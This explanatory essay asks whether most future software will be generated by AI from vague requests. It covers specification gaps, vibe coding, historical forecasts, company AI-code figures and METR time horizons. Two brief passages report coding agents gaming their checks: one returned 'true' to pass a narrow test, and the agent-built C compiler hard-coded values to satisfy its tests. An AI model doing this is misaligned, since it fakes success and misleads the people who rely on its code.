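# Will most future software be generated by machine learning from vague requests, and what are the risks?

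## What does it mean to make software from a vague request?

For most of the history of computing, people got software by writing it in a programming language or paying someone else to write it. Now a person can describe a program in ordinary language, and a large language model, an AI system trained on text and code, will write it. The description may be one sentence or a folder of documents. The person may read the resulting code closely, test it a little, or use it without checking it. Whether the result can be trusted depends largely on how much the description specifies and on who checks the decisions left to the model.

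### One request

The manager of a small clinic types a sentence into an AI coding tool: "Make a booking page where patients can choose a doctor and a time and get a confirmation by email." Anyone can understand that, and a model can produce a page from it in minutes. But the manager has not said

- how long an appointment lasts;
- what happens when two patients press the button for the same slot at the same moment;
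- how late a patient may cancel, and whether the slot then reopens;
- whether patients must prove who they are before they see or change a booking;
- which members of staff can read the reason for a visit;
- what the page does if the confirmation email bounces.

Suppose the list runs to twenty independent questions, each with two answers that fit the manager's sentence. Then 2^20 programs, just over a million, satisfy the request, and each behaves differently. A request that many programs with different behaviour would satisfy is an *underspecified request*. Many of the differences wouldn't matter to anyone at the clinic, but some of the programs would show one patient's medical complaint to another patient.

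A running program does something in every situation that arises, including those the request didn't cover. If two patients press the button at the same time, the page will accept both, refuse one, or crash. So the code contains an answer to every question the manager skipped, whether or not anyone chose it. That answer usually comes from patterns the model learned in training.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what the program does. In his example, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. A typical model writes code that keeps one copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which would give 1, 3, 4. The code runs without error and is correct under one reading of the request.

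Sometimes users have not decided what they want. In November 2026, Chen, a reporter for a Chinese news site, asked a Tencent tool for an assistant that would learn the site's style and draft articles from interview recordings (Chen, 2026, *用Vibe Coding“手搓” 应用？*). Ten minutes later the tool had produced an interface that looked complete, but the assistant could not draft anything until someone connected it to a language model, set up a server and agreed to pay the running costs. Chen had not thought to mention any of these. A software developer interviewed for the article said that people often do not know what they want, and that a vague request then gets them an average product.

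### Stating what a program should do, and checking that it does

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. A *specification* states what the program should do, but not how. "No doctor has two appointments at once" is a specification for one part of the booking page. It becomes a *formal specification* when someone writes it in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check a program against it. The appointment rule could be written as "for any two different confirmed bookings a and b with the same doctor, end(a) ≤ start(b) or end(b) ≤ start(a)."

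A *bug* is a fault in a program's behaviour, whether or not it breaks the program's specification. If the page double-books a doctor despite the rule above, it breaks the specification. If it lets strangers cancel each other's appointments and nobody wrote a rule about that, it breaks no specification, but the manager would still consider it wrong.

Lahiri separates specification, which states what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. He describes several ways of checking. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, which comes from a source that testers call a *test oracle*. Tests take little effort, but they cover finitely many cases. A clinic with four doctors and sixteen slots a day has 64 slots, each free or taken, so a single day's diary has 2^64 possible states. A computer trying a billion of them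 every second would need almost six centuries to try them all. A runtime check tests the rule each time the live page handles a booking, so it catches a violation only when one happens. A *proof* is a chain of logical reasoning that covers every permitted input at once. *Formal verification* means that a machine has checked such a proof.

Even a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A page that turns every patient away satisfies the no-overlap rule. A specification is *sound* if it rejects no correct program and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. The no-overlap rule is incomplete, and if the clinic runs group sessions, it is also unsound. People easily miss such gaps. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled as "strong" a formal specification GPT-4 had written for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, yet a function that always returned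 an empty list would have met it.

### How models learn to write code, and what an agent adds

Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text and code, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each fragment from the ones before it. Much of the code comes from public repositories, and Kemper (2025) points out in *When the Vibes Are Off* that it includes their common mistakes and insecure habits. After enough training, the model can continue a comment such as "sort the bookings by time" with code that does so, because similar comments came before similar code in its training data.

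The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checking program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. According to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, the major new stage of 2025 was training against automatically checkable rewards, such as those for mathematics and code puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 applying this method to code, and that the results came in November, when their coding tools went from often working to mostly working.

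A script can check that the clinic's page loads and that a booking reaches the database, but it can't check whether receptionists should see the reason for a visit until somebody has decided that. So this kind of training probably helps most where someone has already supplied the right answer, and less with the questions the manager skipped.

A *coding agent* is a model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. *Waypoint* (2026) describes it as a language model combined with software, commonly called a harness, that lets it move through a project's files, change them and run tools. Willison's short definition in *What is agentic engineering?* is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and he considers the ability to execute code the decisive part. For the clinic, the agent creates the files, starts the page, submits a trial booking, gets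 an error message, edits the code and tries again until the booking goes through.

The loop is good at removing faults that cause visible errors, but a page can run smoothly, with no error message, and still let strangers cancel appointments. The agent can test for that or stop and ask, and its users would often like it to ask. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% said one reason they stepped in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way.

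### From reading every line to never seeing the code

People who use these tools differ widely in how much of the code they look at. Willison (2026) summarised a scale proposed by Dan Shapiro, with six levels numbered from zero to five. At level zero, the model is a sophisticated autocomplete. At level two, the programmer works alongside the model and still reviews every line. At level three, the model writes most of the code and the programmer becomes a full-time reviewer. At level four, people work on specifications and plans while agents do the rest. Level five is the "dark factory", named after factories so automated that they can run with the lights off.

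In the middle of this scale, developers rely on a written plan for much of what they used to do by reading the code. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) wrote down what a feature should and should not do, and one defined completion as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drafted plans with the agent, partly to reduce later review and repair, and some called this an emerging form of specification-driven development. These plans are mostly in ordinary language, so a reviewer can compare the code with them, but no machine can check it against them mechanically, which is an objection Lahiri raises to such documents in general.

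*Vibe coding*, at the far end, means getting software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the code without reading it. Karpathy coined the term in a post on X in February 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that he spoke his requests aloud, always pressed "Accept All", and no longer read the diffs, which list what has changed. He pasted error messages back in without comment. If a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A year later, he called the post a throwaway tweet and recalled that models had then been good enough mainly for fun projects and demos (reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One*, 2026). By then he was promoting another term, "agentic engineering", for professional work.

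The term "vibe coding" has spread well beyond its original meaning. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and arrived at two definitions. The minimum one requires only that a developer states intent mainly in natural language and that a model generates and revises the code. The strict one, which is Karpathy's, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts it mainly because of how it behaves. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, argues for keeping the strict sense and using "agentic programming" for when people have a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. The distinction matters because the two practices fail in different ways.

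Some professionals also don't read the code that AI writes for them. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the AI team at the security company StrongDM, whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. The team works instead on specifications and on "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish. Ordinary tests had not been enough, because the agent sometimes passed a narrow test with code that just returned "true". The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the project's code, and estimates what fraction of the runs through them would satisfy a user. Neither StrongDM's engineers nor the clinic manager read the code, but the engineers have stated far more of what they want.

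Most working developers seem to fall somewhere in between, and where they fall is changing. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, who planned and supervised closely even though they did not always read the code. In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, while 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Both figures are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. The survey also suggests that habit matters more than the task. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave an agent, while differences between kinds of task explained about 2%.

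In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026), an experienced programmer, admits that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, even for software in production. He compares this to relying on another team's service without reading its source code, though he notes that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

### Three meanings of "most software"

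A claim that "most software" will come from vague requests may refer to the share of code that models write, the share of programs whose code nobody reads, or the share of a program's behaviour that nobody specified. These shares can differ widely.

An imaginary group of clinics has ten programs. Engineers wrote one by hand, a patient-record system of 91,000 lines. The other nine are small tools of 1,000 lines each, including the booking page. An agent wrote them at the request of office staff, and nobody has read the code. If the decisions about each program's behaviour could be counted, the record system would have 900, of which its written requirements settle 540. The nine tools would have 100 in total, of which the staff's requests settled 10.

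At that point, models have written 9,000 of the 100,000 lines, nine out of ten programs are unread, and no specification covers 450 of the 1,000 decisions. The table shows the same group after each of two later changes.

| Situation | Code that models wrote | Programs nobody reads | Behaviour nobody specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers type the record system by hand | 9% | 90% | 45% |
| Agents rewrite it from the same requirements; engineers read every line | 100% | 90% | 45% |
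| Engineers also write down the 360 missing decisions | 100% | 90% | 9% |

Counting programs makes the unread share look large, because a tool with three users counts as much as the record system. The share would be smaller if we counted hours of use. The unspecified share can also mislead, because it was never zero. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* observes that programmers have long built on other people's code libraries with little more than a short description and many unwritten assumptions. The 45% in the first two rows also doesn't show who made the unwritten decisions. When engineers typed the record system, a person made each of the 360 decisions, perhaps without noticing. In the rewrite, the model made them, and the engineers who read the code may not notice that there was a choice.

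Published figures usually concern the first meaning, which is the easiest to log. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) put the share of his code that he had not typed himself at about 95%. He was describing who wrote the code, and he treated StrongDM's rule against reading code as a separate and more radical step. The unspecified share is much harder to measure, because the number of decisions in a program depends on how finely one divides its behaviour.

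## Who has predicted that software will be made this way, and how did earlier predictions fare?

Since the 1950s, forecasters have predicted that people will soon get programs just by saying what they want. Most of them expected both that a machine would write the code and that the person asking would no longer need to be exact. Machines have taken over the lower levels of coding several times, but until the 2020s users still had to be exact. It remains unclear how far that has changed.

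### "Automatic programming" around 1960

The first programmers wrote machine code, the numbers that a processor carries out directly. An assembler let them write short names in place of the numbers. A compiler turned formulas or English-like statements into machine code. People called this "automatic programming". According to a book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), they hoped that scientists and other users would write programs themselves instead of going to specialists, and the phrase didn't mean that programming had become automatic.

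In *Software as Labor Process*, Ensmenger and Aspray link the appeal of these languages to a labour problem. Employers found programmers scarce, expensive and hard to manage, and computer manufacturers offered a way to do without them. General Electric promoted its G-WIZ compiler as a way for managers to do their own programming. IBM advertised its language PL/1 with "Susie Meyers", a young woman with no programming experience. At the end of the 1950s, TIME's *How to Talk to a Tool* reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had an "English-like language" that any good machinist could learn, making it possible to "dump the mathematicians" who coded instructions for machine tools.

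The General Electric claim still circulates, usually as "managers can now do their own programming". Ensmenger and Aspray trace it to a RAND Corporation symposium that the trade magazine *Datamation* printed in November 1962. According to *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, a recent essay on the future of programming, the person quoted there was sceptical of the idea. The best-known forecast of the period therefore comes from a sceptic describing a sales pitch. The WIZ compiler for General Electric's GE-235 computer, apparently the product behind the claim or a close relative, accepted algebraic formulas, so it suited engineers but would have been little use to a manager who wanted a sales report.

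People with experience of compilers had already made this point. At a symposium on machine translation in February 1960, someone suggested that linguists could now write working programs without knowing the computer. *Questions and Discussion* (1960) records the reply of a speaker named Mersel, who called the machine "an idiot" and said that scientists who tried this got into trouble because they still had to know both the machine and their problem.

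The sales pitch was partly true. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, call Fortran arguably a greater step forward than anything that came after it, because it let many more scientists use computers without hiring a programmer. But demand for programmers kept growing. Ensmenger and Aspray cite a widely quoted 1967 industry study that counted 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Willis Ware gave a reason in a 1965 editorial that they also quote: better languages shorten the writing of code, but not the thinking and analysis that come before it.

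In 1985, the software engineering researcher David Parnas explained why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Some people hoped to write the specification and let a computer find the program. Parnas replied that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. The earliest paper he knew on the subject dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Its "automatic" system was an assembler, which punched the right holes when the programmer typed a code such as CLA. The phrase later referred to Fortran, and then to the higher-level languages that followed.

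Parnas thought that each step towards automatic programming had made software somewhat more reliable, because it left the programmer fewer details to handle. He doubted that the next step would do much for missile defence. He argued that writing a specification is itself programming if it describes the steps of a calculation, and that people make mistakes in specifications that describe only the desired result, just as they do in programs. For missile defence, nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust, and without one automatic programming was "no help at all".

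*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* applies the same history to AI: programmers' tools have moved to higher levels before, and no one should be surprised if they do so again. That seems right about who will write the code, but a language model's choices affect the program in a way a compiler's usually don't. A compiler makes choices its user never sees, such as where in the processor to keep a number, but with few exceptions they don't change what the program computes. The choices a model makes to fill in an underspecified request do change it. So the success of compilers is good evidence that people will stop reading the lower-level code, but rather weak evidence that they can safely do so.

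### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, thought that instructing machines in ordinary language would make programming harder. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he rejected the assumption that people and machines divide a fixed amount of work, so that the human does less when the machine does more. Communicating is work too, he argued, and a badly chosen interface can add to the work of both.

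In Dijkstra's account of the history of mathematics, Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to prose. Progress resumed when Europeans such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols. He argued that symbols help because using them means following a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense, so schoolchildren can do what once took a genius. Ordinary language lacks this protection. Its "naturalness", Dijkstra wrote, is the ease with which we can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

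One could reply that models now resolve much of the ambiguity by themselves, and an example from Rich and Waters helps to test this. They describe in English a small function that returns the decimal value of an octal (base-8) number in a string of characters, or −1 if the string doesn't contain one. Given "17", it returns 15. The description is clear enough for a programmer, but it doesn't specify whether the number may have a minus sign, or what to do if the number is too big for the computer to store.

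A careful reader can work out whether the function should accept a minus sign. If it accepted negative numbers, −1 could mean either "minus one" or "this isn't a number", so it shouldn't accept them. Rich and Waters's program rejects signs for this reason, and a current model would probably do the same. But nothing in the request settles what the function should do with a number too large for the computer's integers. Their program lets the arithmetic overflow. On a computer with 16-bit integers that wrap around, the octal number 177777 (65,535 in decimal) would come out as −1, and the program would report a valid number as invalid. A model might use larger integers or raise an error instead. The right choice depends on what the rest of the software expects.

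So the reply holds for ambiguities that a model can resolve from context, which are very common, but not for decisions that nobody has made. A model can make a sensible guess about those, but the user has to find out whether the guess was acceptable.

*Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* usefully divides the work of communicating with a machine into stating what one wants, translating it, resolving ambiguities and verifying that the result matches. In these terms, Dijkstra feared that the effort people saved on the first task would be outweighed by extra work on the other three. The essay accepts his case for operating systems and compilers but rejects it for most applications built today. It argues that nobody can define "correct" for a social media app in advance, and that product managers have always written their requirements in ordinary language. They and the programmers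 discover what they want by building something and changing it, and a model speeds that up.

This argument is strong when a wrong guess is easy to see, as when a user dislikes a page's layout and asks for another. It's much weaker for errors like the overflow, which could go unnoticed in a business application for years until a large enough number triggered it. Many applications contain both kinds of decision, so Dijkstra's objection probably applies more to parts of programs than to whole kinds of program.

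Dijkstra did moderately well as a forecaster. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They took more than forty years to arrive, but getting some kind of program out of them turned out to be easy, which he clearly didn't expect. He also imagined a world in which people had only ever used their native language with computers, and guessed that computer science there would consist mainly of struggling towards a formal system. Language models came about differently, through training on an enormous stock of programs that people had already written in formal languages, and they still produce programs in those languages.

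### The design tools of the 1980s

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers tried to generate programs from something closer to the user's own description. *Computer Programming Using Natural Language* (Berkeley, Otten and colleagues, 1976) describes GENIE, a system meant to produce a program from a manager's ordinary-language instructions to a clerk and one or more worked examples of the calculation, preferably at least two.

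In the 1980s, vendors sold design tools called computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, tools. An analyst drew diagrams of a company's data and procedures, and the tool generated some or all of the code. Researchers pursued a stricter version of this idea with formal specification languages such as Z and VDM. Laurence Tratt, a programming language researcher, recounts in *How Might Generative AI Change Programming?* (2022) that they planned to convert the finished specification into a program automatically, or to have semi-skilled programmers do it mechanically. Neither approach became the normal way to make software. The ambitious CASE products largely fell out of favour in the 1990s, and Tratt notes that big systems still rarely use formal specifications, although many everyday tools for finding bugs grew out of that research.

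Tratt's explanation is that a complete specification is at least as hard to write as the program. It has to contain everything the programmer would have decided, including many details no customer would think to mention, and usually extra information to make proofs possible. For example, a customer who wants a fast program also wants, in effect, the hash maps (structures for looking things up quickly) that it uses. If someone replaced them all with plain lists, the program would do the same things but could become unpleasantly slow.

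Rich and Waters found the same problem when they drew their octal function as a diagram of states and transitions, a standard notation at the time. The diagram showed exactly which characters could appear and was easy to change, but it still didn't specify what to do with a number that was too big. They add that a specialised notation is essentially useless outside its own domain, and that combining several was an unsolved problem.

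The tools that succeeded were narrow. With a "screen painter", a user drew a data-entry form and a generator wrote the code to run it. Spreadsheets let millions of people get results without a programmer. But users of complex spreadsheets had in effect become programmers themselves, since, as Rich and Waters observe, maintaining such a spreadsheet over the years is very much like maintaining a program.

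Their paper also contains the most careful early treatment of this forecast, which they call the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming. In it, an end user who knows only the business writes a brief requirement, and a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program without human help. The system works for any kind of business. Rich and Waters thought that no system could meet all of these conditions at once. A requirement can be brief only if it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and a listener can fill the gaps only by knowing the subject. The system would therefore need expert knowledge of every field, and they saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was anywhere near that. Every project of the time gave up either direct use by ordinary people, generality, or full automation.

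Rich and Waters also argued that no requirement can ever be complete. Even a cash machine's would have to cover how the bank protects stored passwords from its own staff, and what happens after every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the central computer or the lines between them. They concluded that a person or machine implementing a requirement has to make a good-faith effort to satisfy its spirit.

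More than thirty years later, large language models have removed the obstacle that Rich and Waters considered decisive. A model trained on accounting textbooks and accounting software can fill many of the gaps in a manager's request. The rest of their account has proved accurate. They expected users to discover what they wanted through continual dialogue, and they wanted systems to explain the assumptions they had added so that users could correct them. They wrote that future tools would be more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens, saving a lot of work but leaving plenty to do.

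### Forecasts since 2017

Andrej Karpathy made an influential forecast in a 2017 post called "Software 2.0", eight years before he coined "vibe coding". He was then head of AI at Tesla, whose driver-assistance system relied on neural networks, the approach he was recommending. The technology publisher O'Reilly summarised his claim: for many tasks, it is easier to collect data than to write the program explicitly. Developers would train a network on examples of the right behaviour, and the network would replace the code.

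O'Reilly's article agreed about games such as chess and Go, where records of play are plentiful and nobody can write down how to play well. It also cited Google's Jeff Dean, who reported that 500 lines of machine-learning code had replaced 500,000 lines in Google Translate. The article expected billing to stay in ordinary code, because the rules are simple to program and suitable training data is hard to imagine. That distinction has held up, since networks took over tasks such as translation while billing still runs on ordinary code. Surprisingly, networks have also learned to write ordinary code.

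Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor, published *The End of Programming* in Communications of the ACM in January 2023. He predicted that AI systems that people train rather than program would replace most software, "for all but very specialized applications". An AI would write any simple programs that people still needed, and humans would at most supervise. Welsh had recently co-founded Fixie.ai, a start-up building AI for software teams, and stood to gain if he was right. He set no deadline, but said he would be amazed if computer science were still taught the same way in thirty years, or even ten.

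Welsh expected people to keep thinking about what they wanted. He wrote that most of the intellectual work would go into finding the right examples, training data and ways to evaluate the result. But he thought a few good examples would usually be enough, which comes closer than most modern forecasts to saying that vague requests will work.

The most quoted figure comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. He said on the 20VC podcast, in *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (31 March 2025), that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, but that "authorship is still going to be human", with developers guiding the AI through prompts. Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* reported his remarks. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and Scott had played a central part in its partnership with OpenAI. People who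 repeat the figure tend to leave out the qualification about authorship. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) gives it as a prediction that AI will generate 95% of all code by 2030.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which also sells a coding model, predicted a much earlier date. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they were making and make the main design decisions.

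Researchers in formal methods also expect AI to generate much of the code, but they don't expect vague requests to be enough. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof assistant Lean, expects AI to write "a great deal of the world's software" and the writing of precise specifications to become the core of engineering. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* predicts that companies will throw code away and regenerate it whenever their requirements change. It argues that requirements in ordinary language will probably never allow this without constant human checking. Both writers have a professional interest in formal methods, much as Scott and Amodei have a commercial interest in coding models.

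### Which forecasts have come due

| Forecast | Who will write the code | How exact requests will be | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric's promotion, 1962 | A compiler | Simple enough for managers | Immediately |
| Karpathy, 2017 | Nobody, for many tasks: a trained network replaces it | As exact as the training examples | No date |
| Welsh, 2023 | AI, where any code remains | A few good examples | No firm date |
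| Amodei, 2025 | AI, for 90% and then perhaps nearly all | People still make the main design decisions | September 2025 and March 2026 |
| Scott, 2025 | AI, for 95% | Prompts, with human authorship | March 2030 |
| De Moura, 2026 | AI, for "a great deal" | Formal specifications | No date |
| *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* | Software tools, for nearly all | Formal specifications | "A few years" for the tools |

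Amodei's first deadline passed without the change he described, at least across the industry. Five months after that deadline, De Moura put the AI-generated share of new code at Google and Microsoft at 25–30%, though those figures may already have been somewhat old. Amodei hedged his second prediction with "may", which makes it harder to prove wrong, but nothing suggests that AI was writing essentially all code by March 2026. He seems to have been wrong mainly about speed, since individual programmers were reporting shares above 90% during 2026.

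Scott's prediction of 95% is for 2030. It could easily come true in a weak sense, because he didn't say whether he was counting lines, programs or only new code. Old code changes slowly, so a company's new code could be 95% AI-generated while most of the code it runs is still code that people wrote.

Sceptics have also been wrong. According to O'Reilly, the AI researcher Peter Norvig argued in the years before language models that machine learning could generate short programs but not long ones. Tratt wrote in December 2022 that models of the kind then available were unlikely to produce even moderately large programs without specifications about as long as the code. He doubted that a hundred rounds of correction would give him warehouse software with exactly the features he needed. De Moura reports that Anthropic has since used a team of AI agents to build a compiler for the C language in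 two weeks, for less than $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system.

That result settles the doubts about length, but it is weaker evidence about Tratt's warehouse. C has a published standard, and the agents had test suites to check their work against, so other people had already made most of the decisions. Even so, de Moura criticises the compiler for hard-coding values to satisfy its tests. A warehouse owner has neither a standard nor a test suite, so Tratt's argument, which depends largely on the word "exactly", still has force.

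Forecasters disagree about whether requests will stay vague because they disagree about what an implementer can be trusted to do. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* proposes a thought experiment in which a government hires two rival contractors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it, so the first has to allow for the least charitable reading. With a specification like that, a machine could regenerate the program as often as anyone liked. Rich and Waters thought nobody could finish such a specification, because there is no practical limit to the detail needed to constrain an adversary. They preferred to rely on the implementer's good faith and knowledge of the subject, and people who give a coding agent a one-sentence request are relying on something similar.

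## How much software is already made this way?

At some large software companies, AI models now write most of the new code. Google put the share at 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic reported over 90% for September. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies counted slightly different things. There is much less evidence about how vague the requests for this code were, or about programs made by people who can't program.

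### What the companies counted

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the 75% figure in a blog post. The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that human developers review the AI-generated code. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai also said that engineers now supervise teams of agents instead of prompting a model for each piece of code. De Moura's February 2026 figure of 25–30% for Google was therefore out of date, though Google was still well below the 90% that Amodei had predicted.

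Anthropic has published several figures for its own code, nearly all of which comes from its model Claude.

| Company and date | AI-written share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, which developers then review |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Over 80% | Code going into the production codebase |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Over 90% | The same, plus scripts and experimental code (an estimate by the company's leaders) |
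| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

The two middle rows come from The Decoder, which also reports that Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's later count for production code was lower, so Cherny may have been generalising from his own work or counting more loosely.

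The September figure appeared in a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than one posted on social media. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

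These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024, and engineers don't type that much faster now. If engineers typed as much as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. So either the true share is well above 90%, or the filing measured "contributions" and "code" differently. The AI-written share is also a poor measure of human work, because it rises when a model adds more code, even if engineers write just as much as before.

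Other companies' figures measure different things. Snap has reported that AI generates 65% of its new code. Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they submit. This target isn't equivalent to Google's figure, because if every engineer submitted the same amount of code, Meta could reach it with AI involved in only about half of its code.

There is less evidence from outside these companies. Anthropic notes in a study of how people use Claude Code that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. That share includes projects where an agent did very little. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, but all of them already used coding agents, so their answers don't show how common such agents are.

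### Why programmers date the change to November 2025

Many programmers say that coding agents became reliable enough for everyday work in November 2025. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 that month, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and a version of it for long coding tasks. Some accounts name GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.1. Willison (2026) wrote in January that the improvement had been incremental but had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which the agents could solve many harder coding problems.

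In a post that Willison reproduces, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and credited better quality and more persistence on long tasks. The essay *November Inflection* (2026) suggests that the dates differ slightly because people who had been too busy to try the new models finally had time over the Christmas break.

Some programmers have stopped typing code. Adam Tornhill, a programmer quoted in *November Inflection*, had written code for almost four decades. He recalls writing his last lines by hand in late 2025, not knowing then that they were the last. Cherny said in January that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. Paul Ford, a writer and former software executive whom Willison also quotes, had found earlier tools "halting and clumsy". After November, he wrote, an agent could work for a full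 hour and produce whole websites and apps that "may be flawed, but credible". He cleaned up and presented a complicated set of data for a friend, a job he estimated would have cost a client $350,000 in 2021.

These are personal accounts, and people who enjoy a new tool are more likely to write about it. Some of the writers started out sceptical, though. Max Woolf, a data scientist who had doubted coding agents, began with small scripts for collecting data about YouTube videos. He ended up having agents rewrite scikit-learn, a large Python library for machine learning, in Rust. He complained that he couldn't say publicly how much better the models had become "without sounding like an AI hype booster".

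Woolf's agents could consult an existing library to see what each function should do. Similarly, in December 2025, Willison had an agent translate a program for reading web pages from Python into JavaScript in four and a half hours. The original had been built against a comprehensive public test suite, so the agent had both working code and a large set of correct answers. His request was short, but, as with Anthropic's C compiler, other people had already made nearly all the decisions. Ford's websites are better evidence about vague requests, because he had to decide for himself what he wanted. But he had run a software consultancy and was probably much better than most people at noticing what was missing.

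### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what agents can do by comparing them with skilled people. It has people complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each one takes. An agent then attempts the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of completing it. One can write the curve as

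P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the agent's *time horizon*. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would still fail half the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so it couldn't be trusted with work of that length. If β were 1, the same agent would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

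Researchers outside METR have found the trend more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people ordinarily differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the newest result, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

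Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the task set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so earlier estimates for the strongest models depended on rather few tasks.

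The biggest limitation of these tasks for predicting what happens with vague requests is that a program can check the answers, so somebody has already decided what counts as success, at least as far as the checker tests it. METR has also tried tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The designs are improving, though. Staff rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

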